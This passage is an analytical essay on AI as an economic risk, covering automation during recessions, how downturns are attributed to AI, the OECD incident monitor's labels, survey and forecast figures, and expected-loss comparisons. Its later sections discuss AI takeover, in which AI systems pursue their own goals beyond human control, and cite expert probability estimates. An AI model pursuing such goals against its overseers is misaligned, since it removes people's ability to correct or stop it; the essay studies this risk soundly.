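Gopinath said that when profits are high, companies can afford to buy new technology and keep the workers it could replace. When sales fall, they let those workers go. She cited research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that nearly 90% of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s happened in the first year of a recession. After the 2008 financial crisis, many companies automated the work instead of rehiring people.

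If AI follows this pattern, the next recession could threaten many more jobs than earlier ones did, including highly skilled office jobs. Gopinath estimated that 30% of jobs in advanced economies, 20% in emerging markets and 18% in low-income countries were at risk of replacement. These are jobs that AI might be able to do, and actual losses would probably be much smaller.

She also argued that the long-term unemployed may stop repaying their mortgages and credit cards, which would weaken the banks. The job losses would also raise the risk of her other two dangers, herding by trading models and errors in inventory planning, because the models would have little data on a recession in which so many office workers lost their jobs. She stressed that she was describing a significant risk, "not making a prediction".

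The historical evidence for the first step is disputed. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined recoveries in 17 rich countries. They found that outside the United States, industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots had not recovered their jobs more slowly than others in recent decades. Jobless recoveries in the United States may therefore be partly due to its labour laws or the kinds of recession it has had. AI's effect on recoveries may also be stronger or weaker than that of earlier automation. AI can replace a wider range of workers, but companies can often start using it without waiting for a recession to reorganise their factories.

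If Gopinath is right, steady employment during a boom is poor evidence that AI is harmless to jobs, because companies may be keeping workers they no longer need. Economists would also find it harder to tell how much of a recession is due to AI. Suppose expensive energy causes a recession that on its own would have raised unemployment to 7%, and companies' use of AI raises it to 9%. AI risk in the broad sense includes the extra two percentage points, but official figures will show only 9%.

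## When a downturn counts as caused by AI

Recessions usually have several causes, so anyone who records them as AI risks needs a rule for when AI contributed enough to count. People use at least three rules, often without noticing which. They ask whether the downturn would have happened without AI, whether AI started it or made it worse, or whether an AI system did anything to bring it about. These rules can give different answers for the same event, which explains some of the disagreement over which downturns count as caused by AI.

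### Would it have happened without AI?

Under the but-for test in law, something counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The broad definition of AI risk relies on this test. A bust in AI investment easily passes, since without an AI industry there would be no AI spending to collapse.

It is harder to say what the world without AI would look like. Suppose a country's output is 100 in 2023. An AI boom lifts it to 112 by 2027, and a bust brings it down to 109 in 2028. Without AI, output would have grown steadily to 108 by 2028. The fall from 112 to 109 would not have happened without AI, but the country is still slightly richer than it would have been. An economist who measures AI's overall effect on output will find a gain, but the workers who lost their jobs in 2028 were still harmed. Records of harm don't normally subtract benefits. Road accident statistics,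 for example, leave out the journeys that went well. So a risk register should probably count the lost jobs, even if AI has been good for the economy overall.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. In the spring of 2026, many of the Federal Reserve's market contacts thought a fall in risky assets could start with doubts about AI valuations or with supply shortages from the conflict with Iran. Suppose both happened in the same month and either alone would have caused a recession. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the recession, so under the but-for test neither caused it.

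In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a way around this problem. He defined a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Doubts about AI, heavily indebted funds and nervous banks could together be sufficient for a downturn, while the funds and banks alone would not be. AI would then count as a cause, and so would the shortages.

Many downturns would pass either version of the test. A bust that would not have happened without AI would probably not have happened without cheap loans either, so it is as much a debt crisis as an AI crisis. A database can list the event under both headings, but the overlap matters more to a legislature that has to decide which regulator is responsible.

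### Starting a downturn or making it worse

Journalists and investors often name a recession after the event that triggered it, which can be small. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, several companies building AI data centres can't renew their loans, and a recession follows. If only the trigger counts, this was an interest-rate recession, even though the same rise might have done almost nothing in an economy without the AI debts.

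People could also attribute too much of a downturn to AI. Disappointing results from one AI company might set off selling that does most of its damage in the government bond market, where hedge funds have borrowed heavily for reasons unrelated to AI. Calling that an AI recession would draw attention away from the borrowing.

Measuring how much AI deepened a downturn doesn't require deciding which cause came first. In the earlier example of an energy recession, unemployment would have been 7% without AI and was 9% with it, so AI added two percentage points. That difference is harder to interpret when the causes make each other worse.

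Suppose expensive energy alone would cut output by 1%, and an AI bust alone would also cut it by 1%. Together they cut it by 3%, because some indebted funds could survive either shock but not both. Without the AI bust, the loss would have been 1%, so AI seems to account for two percentage points. By the same reasoning, energy also accounts for two, and the shares add up to four points when only three were lost. If we instead attribute to each cause only the loss it would have caused alone, the shares add up to two points, which leaves one unexplained.

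The Shapley value, game theory's standard method for such cases, averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have arrived. Here it gives 1.5 points to each. This division is fair, but it is still a convention. If a register included only recessions in which AI caused more than half the loss, this one would qualify under the first calculation (two points out of three) but not under the Shapley value. Anyone who reports what percentage of a recession AI caused therefore has to say how they calculated it.

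### What a system did and what people spent

Another test is whether an AI system's behaviour was part of the chain of events, or only people's spending on AI. This test roughly matches the boundary of AI risk in the narrow sense. It is also practical, because investigators can often examine records of a system's actions, as US regulators did with the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash, without having to imagine a world in which the system never existed.

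A crash that AI trading systems cause by selling together passes this test, and so does a displacement shock. An investment bust seems to fail, but it is harder to classify when an AI model's performance contributes to it. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable model that it said was cheap to train. Investors sold because of what the model implied about future demand for chips, not because running it had harmed anyone.

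If that counts as a system's behaviour, nearly every investment bust will pass the test, since investors rarely lose faith in a technology without some news about how well it works. The test is only useful if it separates what a system does for its users from what other people conclude about it. Under this stricter test, the fall in Nvidia's shares does not count. Neither does any part of the February 2026 sell-off that was due to Citrini's fictional memo, since those investors were reacting to an essay.

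A fall in hiring is harder to attribute to AI than a fall in share prices. An employer may stop hiring because AI already does the work, because managers expect it to do the work next year, or because the company needs the money for data centres. AI has replaced workers only in the first case, but employment statistics look the same in all three.

### How the OECD's monitor labels a bubble

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body to which most rich countries belong, has a definition that many governments consult and a public database that applies it. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" causes harm, whether directly or indirectly. There are four kinds of harm, which the research blog beSpacific quotes in full:

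- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) also drafts definitions of more severe events, up to an "AI disaster". A recession is not one of the four harms, though it could harm communities.

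The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies these definitions to the news. According to the OECD, it collects more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, and an AI system selects and sorts the relevant ones. Each article gets a label and a short explanation. The monitor then groups articles about the same event and gives the event their most common label, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains.

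In November 2025 the monitor grouped ten articles in Chinese and Portuguese under the title *Experts Warn of Potential AI Investment Bubble and Economic Risks*. It labelled seven of them hazards, one an incident, and two "complementary information", meaning background. It therefore classified the event as a whole as a hazard.

Two of the articles appeared on the same day under nearly the same headline, about louder warnings from Wall Street and bad loans lurking like cockroaches. The monitor labelled the copy on the news site Phoenix as a hazard, because a bubble "could plausibly lead to" financial losses and economic disruption, but it labelled the copy on Sina as background. One reason given for the Sina label was that the warnings were about the future, which is a poor reason because every hazard is about the future. A better reason was that the danger came from "AI hype and investment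 behavior" and not from any particular system that had malfunctioned or been misused.

The article labelled an incident was about layoffs. According to the monitor's explanation, employers were using AI to automate jobs and cut labour costs, and the harm was already happening. The explanation cites harm to communities, which is reasonable. It also cites "harm to groups of people", which is a misreading of the definition, because that category covers harm to people's health. Unemployment can damage health, but the explanation includes no argument that it had. The other nine articles were not labelled incidents, so the summary of the whole event follows the majority and states that "no actual harm has occurred".

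A later entry, *Potential AI Market Bubble Poses Economic Risk in 2026*, grouped three Bulgarian-language articles from January 2026 that reported the OECD's own concern that an AI bubble could burst and hurt world growth. The monitor labelled all three articles as hazards.

These labels are not evidence of how the OECD classifies a bubble. Both entries carry a notice that their contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, and both mark the summary and the explanation as "AI generated". The labels may also be unreliable because stories about a possible bubble are almost entirely commentary. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*, which describes a tool for a separate collection of incidents, reports that commentary in news articles contributed to wrong classifications. The tool's designers therefore removed it before asking a language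 model to rate how severe each harm was.

Still, careful human readers might also disagree about these articles, because the definition supports both labels. The choice depends mostly on what "development" means. If it covers everything needed to bring AI systems into existence, it includes raising money and building data centres. One of the hazard explanations uses this broad meaning, attributing possible harm to "AI system development and investment dynamics". If it means only the engineering of a system, a lender's mistake falls outside it.

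The word "indirectly" adds to the ambiguity because the definition doesn't limit how many steps may lie between the system and the harm. For example, a model's success might encourage investors to fund data centres. If the data centres' owners then default, a bank might refuse a loan to a bakery, which closes. Someone could call the closure an indirect result of developing AI, while others could object that the model's part in it ended several steps earlier. As in the EU AI Act, it is also unclear whether "harm to property" includes lost savings, though the monitor tags both entries "Economic/Property".

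The wide reading implies that a recession can be an AI incident, which its users may not want. A hazard is something that could lead to an incident, so if a bubble is a hazard because it could cause a recession, the recession must be an AI incident. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident avoids this because it requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system. A database could remove the ambiguity by stating whether "development" includes financing. Until it does, a rise in the number of hazards could reflect either more dangerous AI systems or more news coverage of share prices.

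### What the Federal Reserve's contacts meant by AI

The Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts leaves even more room for interpretation, because respondents choose their own categories. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask a small group of people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would do the most damage to the US financial system. In autumn 2025, 30% of respondents named AI, according to *Fed survey* (2025) from WICPA, an association of accountants in Wisconsin. The share rose to 50% in spring 2026 and 87% that autumn.

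| Survey | People asked | Named AI | Main concerns about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 30% (7) | A change of mood about AI that brings down share prices |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 50% (10) | High share valuations, spending funded by debt, a weaker labour market |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 87% (20) | High share valuations, cyberattacks, complex financing |

The rise from 50% to 87% amounts to ten more people. In such a small group, one person changes the result by four or five percentage points. The contacts are experienced professionals, but they are not a random sample of the financial industry. In both earlier reports, the Federal Reserve stated that the answers should not be taken as its own views.

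Survey contacts name the shocks that would have the greatest negative impact "if realized", not the most probable ones, so a contact could name AI while thinking a crash very unlikely. The 87% figure also doesn't mean that AI poses the greatest danger, as the International Business Times headline suggested. In spring 2026 only 20% of contacts named cyberattacks, but the Fed reported that respondents thought a successful one could have the most severe consequences. In the autumn, according to 樊, respondents considered cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt the most severe, although more of them had named AI.

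The meaning of the answer also changed between surveys. In autumn 2025, contacts who named AI were mainly thinking of an investment bust. By spring, some also worried that widespread use of AI would weaken the labour market, which is closer to a displacement shock. In the autumn 2026 report, as quoted by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), the cybersecurity concern covered both attacks by sophisticated states and damage that advanced AI models might do themselves. Damage of the second kind is AI risk in the narrow sense, perhaps even loss of control.

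Contacts also mentioned AI under other headings. In spring 2026, contacts who named private credit said that AI was disrupting some companies that had borrowed from private lenders. Many who named a fall in risky assets said that AI valuations might trigger it. So the figure for AI leaves out some AI-related worries and combines others that have little in common.

Part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. The five risks that contacts named most often in autumn 2026 had all gained since spring, perhaps because people were listing more risks or because they had stopped naming others, such as the oil shock that topped the list in spring. The market falls of November did not cause the increase, since the staff had finished asking by the end of October.

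A more useful survey would include separate questions about an investment bust, job losses, trading systems and cyberattacks, and respondents would estimate the probability and damage for each.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A market crash has a date, but if AI damages employment gradually, there may be no event to investigate. The size of the harm also depends on what would have happened without AI.

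In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, and about two dozen large companies and philanthropies backed its launch, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million.

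White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, but most of the missing workers are people employers never hired. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The result depends heavily on the trend line. If annual growth in white-collar employment would have been 0.2 percentage points lower after 2019 even without AI, that explains almost a third of the gap. A drop of about two-thirds of a point would explain all of it. An ageing population or moving office work abroad could lower growth by that much, and a trend line drawn through the years before the pandemic can't show whether either did.

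The researchers cautioned that AI might not fully explain the shortfall and named higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The headline on an NPR interview about their report, Martin's *AI is making it hard for young people to find work* (2026), was more definite.

Rising interest rates fit the timing of the fall in white-collar employment, which peaked while the Federal Reserve was raising rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the summer of 2023. Higher rates discourage companies from expanding and particularly hurt technology firms that rely on investors' money. The strong growth in other jobs counts somewhat against this explanation, but much of that growth came from health care, where demand depends little on interest rates. Hiring had also slowed in industries where one would not expect AI to be the main cause. Bloomberg Government's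 *‘Low-Hire, Low-Fire’ US Job Market Leaves Millions Out of Work* (2025) reported that hiring had stalled in industries from professional services to manufacturing.

Over-hiring fits the timing too. Many technology companies hired far more people in 2021 and 2022 than they turned out to need, then hired fewer for years. This explains a fall from an unusually high level back to the trend. It is a weaker explanation for employment well below the trend, unless companies cut too far or the trend itself was too high.

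The first losses almost certainly had little to do with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only five months before the peak in white-collar employment, and few companies could have reorganised their offices around it that quickly. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before advances in AI threatened more widespread job losses. AI could still account for much of the gap that opened later, but a single total for the whole period would not show whether the cause changed.

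The report's strongest evidence for AI as a cause is a comparison between industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. One would expect this if AI were doing routine work that companies used to give to beginners. An economy-wide rise in interest rates would not obviously produce such a difference.

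But the industries that use AI most are often those that over-hired. *Frozen job ladder*, by economists at the Canadian bank RBC, found that employment had departed most sharply from its earlier trend in finance, insurance and information services. If companies in these industries advertised unusually many junior posts during the boom of 2021 and 2022, the average for the whole period is too high a baseline, and a return to normal would look like a decline.

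RBC's economists thought it too early to conclude that AI had permanently changed the labour market. They reasoned that if AI were replacing large numbers of workers, productivity, or output per hour worked, should be rising quickly. Productivity grew by more than 3% a year when computers and the internet spread through the economy, but the latest figure when RBC wrote was an annual rate of 0.8%. Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, so one low figure is weak evidence. Low productivity growth also doesn't rule out that companies stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which would reduce jobs before it raised productivity.

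Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, has suggested that a long-term oversupply of college graduates is another cause of young people's difficulties. BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* reports that he sees this and the rapid advance of AI as the two main forces behind the change in entry-level work. A surplus of graduates makes it harder for each one to find a job, but it does not reduce the number of jobs. It can therefore help explain why a 23-year-old is out of work, but not why 1.5 million jobs are missing.

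Better data could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could compare companies that hired equally fast during the pandemic and borrowed similar amounts, but adopted AI at different times. A long period of low interest rates would also help, because hiring should then recover if expensive credit was the problem. Central banks were raising rates in late 2026, so such a period was unlikely to come soon.

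For now, AI's share of the gap could plausibly be a tenth (150,000 jobs) or half (750,000). A register that includes any harm AI contributed to could list the missing jobs with a wide range like this one. A register that requires an AI system to have done the work would need evidence from individual employers about why they didn't hire. The OECD's monitor would probably miss most of the harm because it relies on news reports, and newspapers are far more likely to report one company laying off 4,000 people than 4,000 companies each not replacing a retiree.

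## How large and how likely the harm is

People who put a recession and an engineered pandemic in the same risk register can compare them by money lost, deaths, how long the damage lasts and whether recovery is possible. A recession can look enormous in money lost but quite small on the other measures.

### Lost share value and lost output

Gita Gopinath estimated the losses if share prices fell as far as they did after the dot-com boom, and her estimate is the largest widely quoted one for an AI crash. American households would lose over $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's US output, and foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion. Foreign investors lost about $4 trillion in today's money in the dot-com crash, but they now own far more American shares. These details come from *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025), the Catalan newspaper Ara's reprint of Gopinath's article in The Economist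 of 15 October 2025.

The fall in share prices would reduce output by much less than it would reduce shareholders' wealth. Gopinath calculated that households would cut their spending enough to lower US growth by two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. In *The Third Wave*, a speech to an Atlanta Fed conference seven months later, Gopinath (2026) put the effect at 2.5 points, enough to cause a recession on its own. A 2.5-point loss is about $750 billion of output in a year. The loss in share value is $35 trillion, nearly 50 times as much.

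The figures for lost share value and lost output are so far apart because share prices can fall on a change of forecast alone, with no immediate drop in production. A young worker saving for retirement can then buy the same shares for less, and if the old forecast was wrong, the profits would never have arrived anyway. Lost output, by contrast, is goods and services that nobody makes. Adding the two figures would count some of the harm twice, since lower expected output is one reason share prices fall.

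Gopinath's estimate of lost output is fairly close to a separate one. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses research by Bigot and Espic, published by the Banque de France, which implies that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $540 billion, or 1.8% of output. Econbrowser assumed a loss of about $3 trillion for the market falls of autumn 2026, which would cut spending by only $81 billion and slow growth without stopping it.

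### Would a crash be a global catastrophe?

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used two examples to show roughly where their threshold for a global catastrophe lies. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but one that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Seth Baum's 2009 review of the book presents the higher figures as the definition, which makes the threshold look more exact than they intended. Adjusted for inflation, $10 trillion in 2008 is about $15 trillion in 2026.

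If lost share value counts, the crash Gopinath describes would meet the $15 trillion threshold, since shares would lose $35 trillion. The first year's lost output alone would be $750 billion, and the United States would have to lose that much every year for 20 years to reach the threshold.

Past busts suggest that lost share value is the wrong measure of harm. According to Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity*, the dot-com crash had destroyed over $5 trillion of market value by 2002. That is more than half the threshold for a global catastrophe, yet the 2001 recession was one of the mildest on record. The 2008 crisis passes the threshold when measured by lost output. In *The Financial Crisis at 10* (2018), Regis Barnichon, Christian Matthes and Alexander Ziegenbein estimated that it would cost the average American about $70,000 in lifetime income, or roughly $23 trillion nationwide.

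Measuring a bust by lost output makes it easy to overlook the resources wasted during the boom. National accounts record a data centre as output when it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. If a quarter of the hyperscalers' $800 billion of investment in 2026 turned out to be useless, the country would have wasted $200 billion of labour, steel and electricity.

A direct AI catastrophe could cost about as much money as a severe financial crisis. Safety researchers worry that AI could help someone make a dangerous virus, and Covid-19 gives some idea of what a bad pandemic costs. In early 2022 the IMF expected Covid-19 to cost the world more than $12 trillion of output by the end of 2024. Pandemics and financial crises differ much more in how many people they kill. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021.

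### Deaths in recessions

Recessions in rich countries can lower the death rate. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, compared parts of the United States where unemployment rose sharply in 2007–2009 with parts where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the local death rate fell by about 0.5%. For a rise as large as the national one, they estimated a 2.3% fall in the yearly death rate that lasted at least ten years. With about 2.4 million deaths a year, that is roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

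Older people accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction, and most of them had no job to lose. Cleaner air, from less industrial activity and traffic, seems to explain more than a third of it. Comparing areas can't reveal the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as worry about pensions.

Workers who lose their jobs still face a higher risk of death. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. Overall death rates can nevertheless fall in a recession if the laid-off workers are a small group and everyone else breathes cleaner air.

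An investment bust would probably resemble the Great Recession in this respect, since companies would build less and use less power. A displacement shock might be worse for health. AI would keep output from falling, so there would be no reason to expect cleaner air, and data centres would need more electricity. Laid-off workers would face the same dangers as the men in Pennsylvania, without the benefit to everyone else. This is only an inference, because no country has yet had a displacement shock on that scale.

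Recessions in poor countries can cause deaths. *How Many Infants Likely Died in Africa as a Result of the 2008–2009 Global Financial Crisis?* (Friedman and Schady, 2013) estimates that the crisis led to 28,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009, most of them girls. Friedman and Schady used surveys in which 264,000 women in 30 countries reported their children's births and deaths, covering 639,000 births. They estimated how much an infant's chance of dying rose when national income fell, then applied the result to the growth that sub-Saharan Africa lost in the crisis.

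That is an estimate from past patterns, not a count of deaths. It is close to the number of American deaths avoided in a year, but the two don't cancel out, because an infant loses a whole lifetime and many of the Americans gained only a few years. An AI bust might do less harm in Africa than the 2008 crisis did, unless it caused a worldwide financial crisis. Capital Economics expects equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea to suffer most, and a fall in national income rarely causes infant deaths there. Even so, 50,000 deaths are only 0.5% of Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million.

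### How long the damage lasts

The average US recession since 1945 has lasted less than a year. Financial crises do longer damage. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, examined 100 banking crises and found that countries took an average of eight years to regain their earlier income per person, and that half did so within six and a half years.

After a crisis, output returns to its earlier level more easily than to the path it was on. Suppose an economy produces 100 and normally grows by 2% a year. A crisis leaves output 5% below where it would have been, and normal growth then resumes. Output passes 100 again in the third year, which may be reported as a recovery. But it would have been about 106 without the crisis, and it remains 5% below its earlier path in every later year.

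Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data from 190 countries to follow output for ten years after financial and political crises. They found that countries typically regained less than one percentage point of the output they had lost at the low point. The lasting loss ranged from about 4% to 16%, depending on the kind of crisis.

Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, found milder effects. They graded financial distress in 24 rich countries from reports written at the time, to avoid labelling an episode a crisis just because it turned out badly. Output fell after crises and stayed lower, but the average loss was moderate, and losses varied widely between crises.

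Estimates of lasting losses also depend on the growth rate assumed to be normal. AI spending may have been adding nearly a percentage point to US growth in 2026. If an economist treats that faster growth as normal and extends it to 2035, the estimated loss from a bust will include output that the country could never have sustained.

Countries therefore recover from financial crises in the sense that growth resumes, people find work and governments can change their policies, though they may never regain what they lost. Extinction would allow no recovery. Loss of control could also be permanent, even if it killed nobody. Paul Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) describes hearing Christiano tell a Toronto audience that he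 thought many people would probably die, but that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not. A takeover that killed nobody would rank below a pandemic on deaths alone, but far above one if the chance of recovery also counts.

### Forecasts of a crash or recession

Few forecasters have published a probability that AI will cause a recession. Most of the available numbers answer other questions.

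Some forecasts cover recessions in general. On 8 November 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a US recession that year at almost zero, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). These traders bet real money, but the year had less than eight weeks left, so the price is nearly useless for judging a bust in 2028. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reported that forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly survey also expected continued growth and gave a low probability to a fall in output.

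EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in Bank of America's November poll chose an AI bubble as the top tail risk (an unlikely event that would do great damage). Like the 87% in the Federal Reserve's survey, this is a share of respondents, not a probability.

Forecasting firms tend to describe a single future without giving its probability. On 22 October, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard predicted that the AI boom would end in early 2028. *AI崩盘终极推演*, an article by 董 for a Chinese financial news site, reports that Perkins expected technology shares to fall by 40%, wiping out about $20 trillion. He also expected US output to drop by about two percentage points and around 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres to be lost. He still expected only a mild recession and no repeat of 2008, because private-sector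 finances were healthy and the Federal Reserve had ample room to cut interest rates. He put lenders' losses at $125 billion to $190 billion, less than 1% of the lost share value.

Capital Economics thought the United States could avoid a recession, but Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reported that it expected the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October 2026 peak at the end of 2027 and AI investment to fall in 2028. Oxford Economics expected a "deep and painful" US recession, according to Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*. The three firms were assessing the same boom in the same few weeks, and they disagreed mainly about how a bust would affect the rest of the economy.

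Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a larger survey, reported in a March 2026 study, about AI's effects on the economy over decades. About 560 people answered between October 2025 and February 2026, including economists, staff of AI companies, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The median economist expected unemployment of 5% to 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. By 2050, rapid progress would have pushed about 10 million Americans out of the labour force, and so out of the unemployment figures. A median forecast is also compatible with a substantial chance of something much worse, since an economist who sees a 20% chance of a crash can still give 5.5% as a median forecast.

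One can instead make a rough estimate from history. The United States has had 12 recessions in the 80 years since 1946, and at that rate a decade has nearly an 80% chance of containing at least one. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's report thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. If that means it has about a one-in-three chance of being the cause, the probability of an AI-led recession within ten years is about 25%. The one-in-three figure is a guess, and 15% or 40% would also be defensible.

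### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ far more. Christiano's are among the highest. He ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he said in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells, he thought the risk was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

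A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless development slowed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now, which fits poorly with the cynics' suspicion that insiders exaggerate the danger to sell shares.

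These numbers are one expert's judgement, and they have risen considerably. According to Longterm Wiki, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover in April 2023, with no three-year limit. In the same post he gave an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, so quoting his takeover estimate as a probability of extinction overstates it.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, though he treats such numbers as guesses.

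Surveys of larger groups have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to debate for several months and then give their estimates. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

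The superforecasters' skill is a reason to take their low estimate seriously, but they predicted AI progress poorly. They gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. The AI specialists did only somewhat better, at 8.6%. All the participants answered before ChatGPT came out, and many might answer differently now. Forecasts of extinction also can't be checked in the usual way, because no one would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

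### Working out the expected loss

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. To compare a recession with extinction in this way, one has to assign a monetary value to lives. Many people dislike doing this, but it makes the assumptions explicit.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of an AI-led recession in the next ten years, and that it would cost the world $2 trillion of output. The $2 trillion allows for Gopinath's $750 billion, a slow second year and losses abroad. The expected loss is then $0.5 trillion.

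Suppose there is also a 5% chance that AI sets off a worldwide financial crisis. A typical rich country has had about a one-in-five chance of a systemic crisis per decade, so this assumes that AI causes a minority of them. If the crisis reduces world output by about 4%, or $5 trillion a year, for ten years, it costs $50 trillion, and the expected loss is $2.5 trillion. That is five times the expected loss from the recession, even though the recession is more likely. Together, the two expected losses come to $3 trillion.

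Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. At $1 million per life, the harm is $8,300 trillion. US regulators value an American life at about $13 million, so $1 million is low even after allowing for lower incomes elsewhere. If the probability of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is $83 trillion, almost 28 times the figure for downturns. The two figures would be equal if the probability were 0.036%, or about 1 in 2,800.

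This ignores everyone who would have been born later. If humanity would otherwise have continued for another 1,000 years with 100 million births a year, extinction would also prevent 100 billion lives. An economist might discount them by 3% a year, so a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today. The 100 billion then count as about 3.3 billion. Someone who thinks a life matters equally whenever it is lived would count all 100 billion in full.

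| Chance of extinction within ten years | Only people alive now | Future people discounted by 3% a year | Future people counted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.08 trillion | $0.12 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 0.01% | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $11 trillion |
| 0.1% | $8 trillion | $12 trillion | $108 trillion |
| 1% | $83 trillion | $116 trillion | $1,083 trillion |
| 10% | $830 trillion | $1,160 trillion | $10,830 trillion |

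Downturns, at $3 trillion, rank above extinction throughout the first row. They rank below it when the probability of extinction is 0.1% or higher, however much weight future generations get. Counting future people changes the ranking only when that probability is between about 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 2,800. The ranking therefore depends more on the probability of extinction than on the value given to future people. This agrees with the view in the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify concern about the largest AI risks.

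The probability of an AI catastrophe is also the number people disagree about most. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.05% per decade. The expected loss from extinction is then about $4 trillion, hardly more than from downturns. Christiano's 10% for a single year, halved because not every takeover would kill most people, gives 5%, or an expected loss of over $400 trillion if nearly everyone died. Doubling the chance of a recession or halving the value of a life changes the comparison far less than switching between these two estimates.

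Someone who gives Christiano's 5% estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, would still put the overall probability at 0.05%, which may be above the break-even point. But the same reasoning works for almost any alarming claim. A finance ministry that accepted it would have to act on every such claim unless it could confidently put the chance of the claim being right below 1%. Nobody has a tested method for telling a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.005%, and the ranking of the two dangers here depends on that difference.

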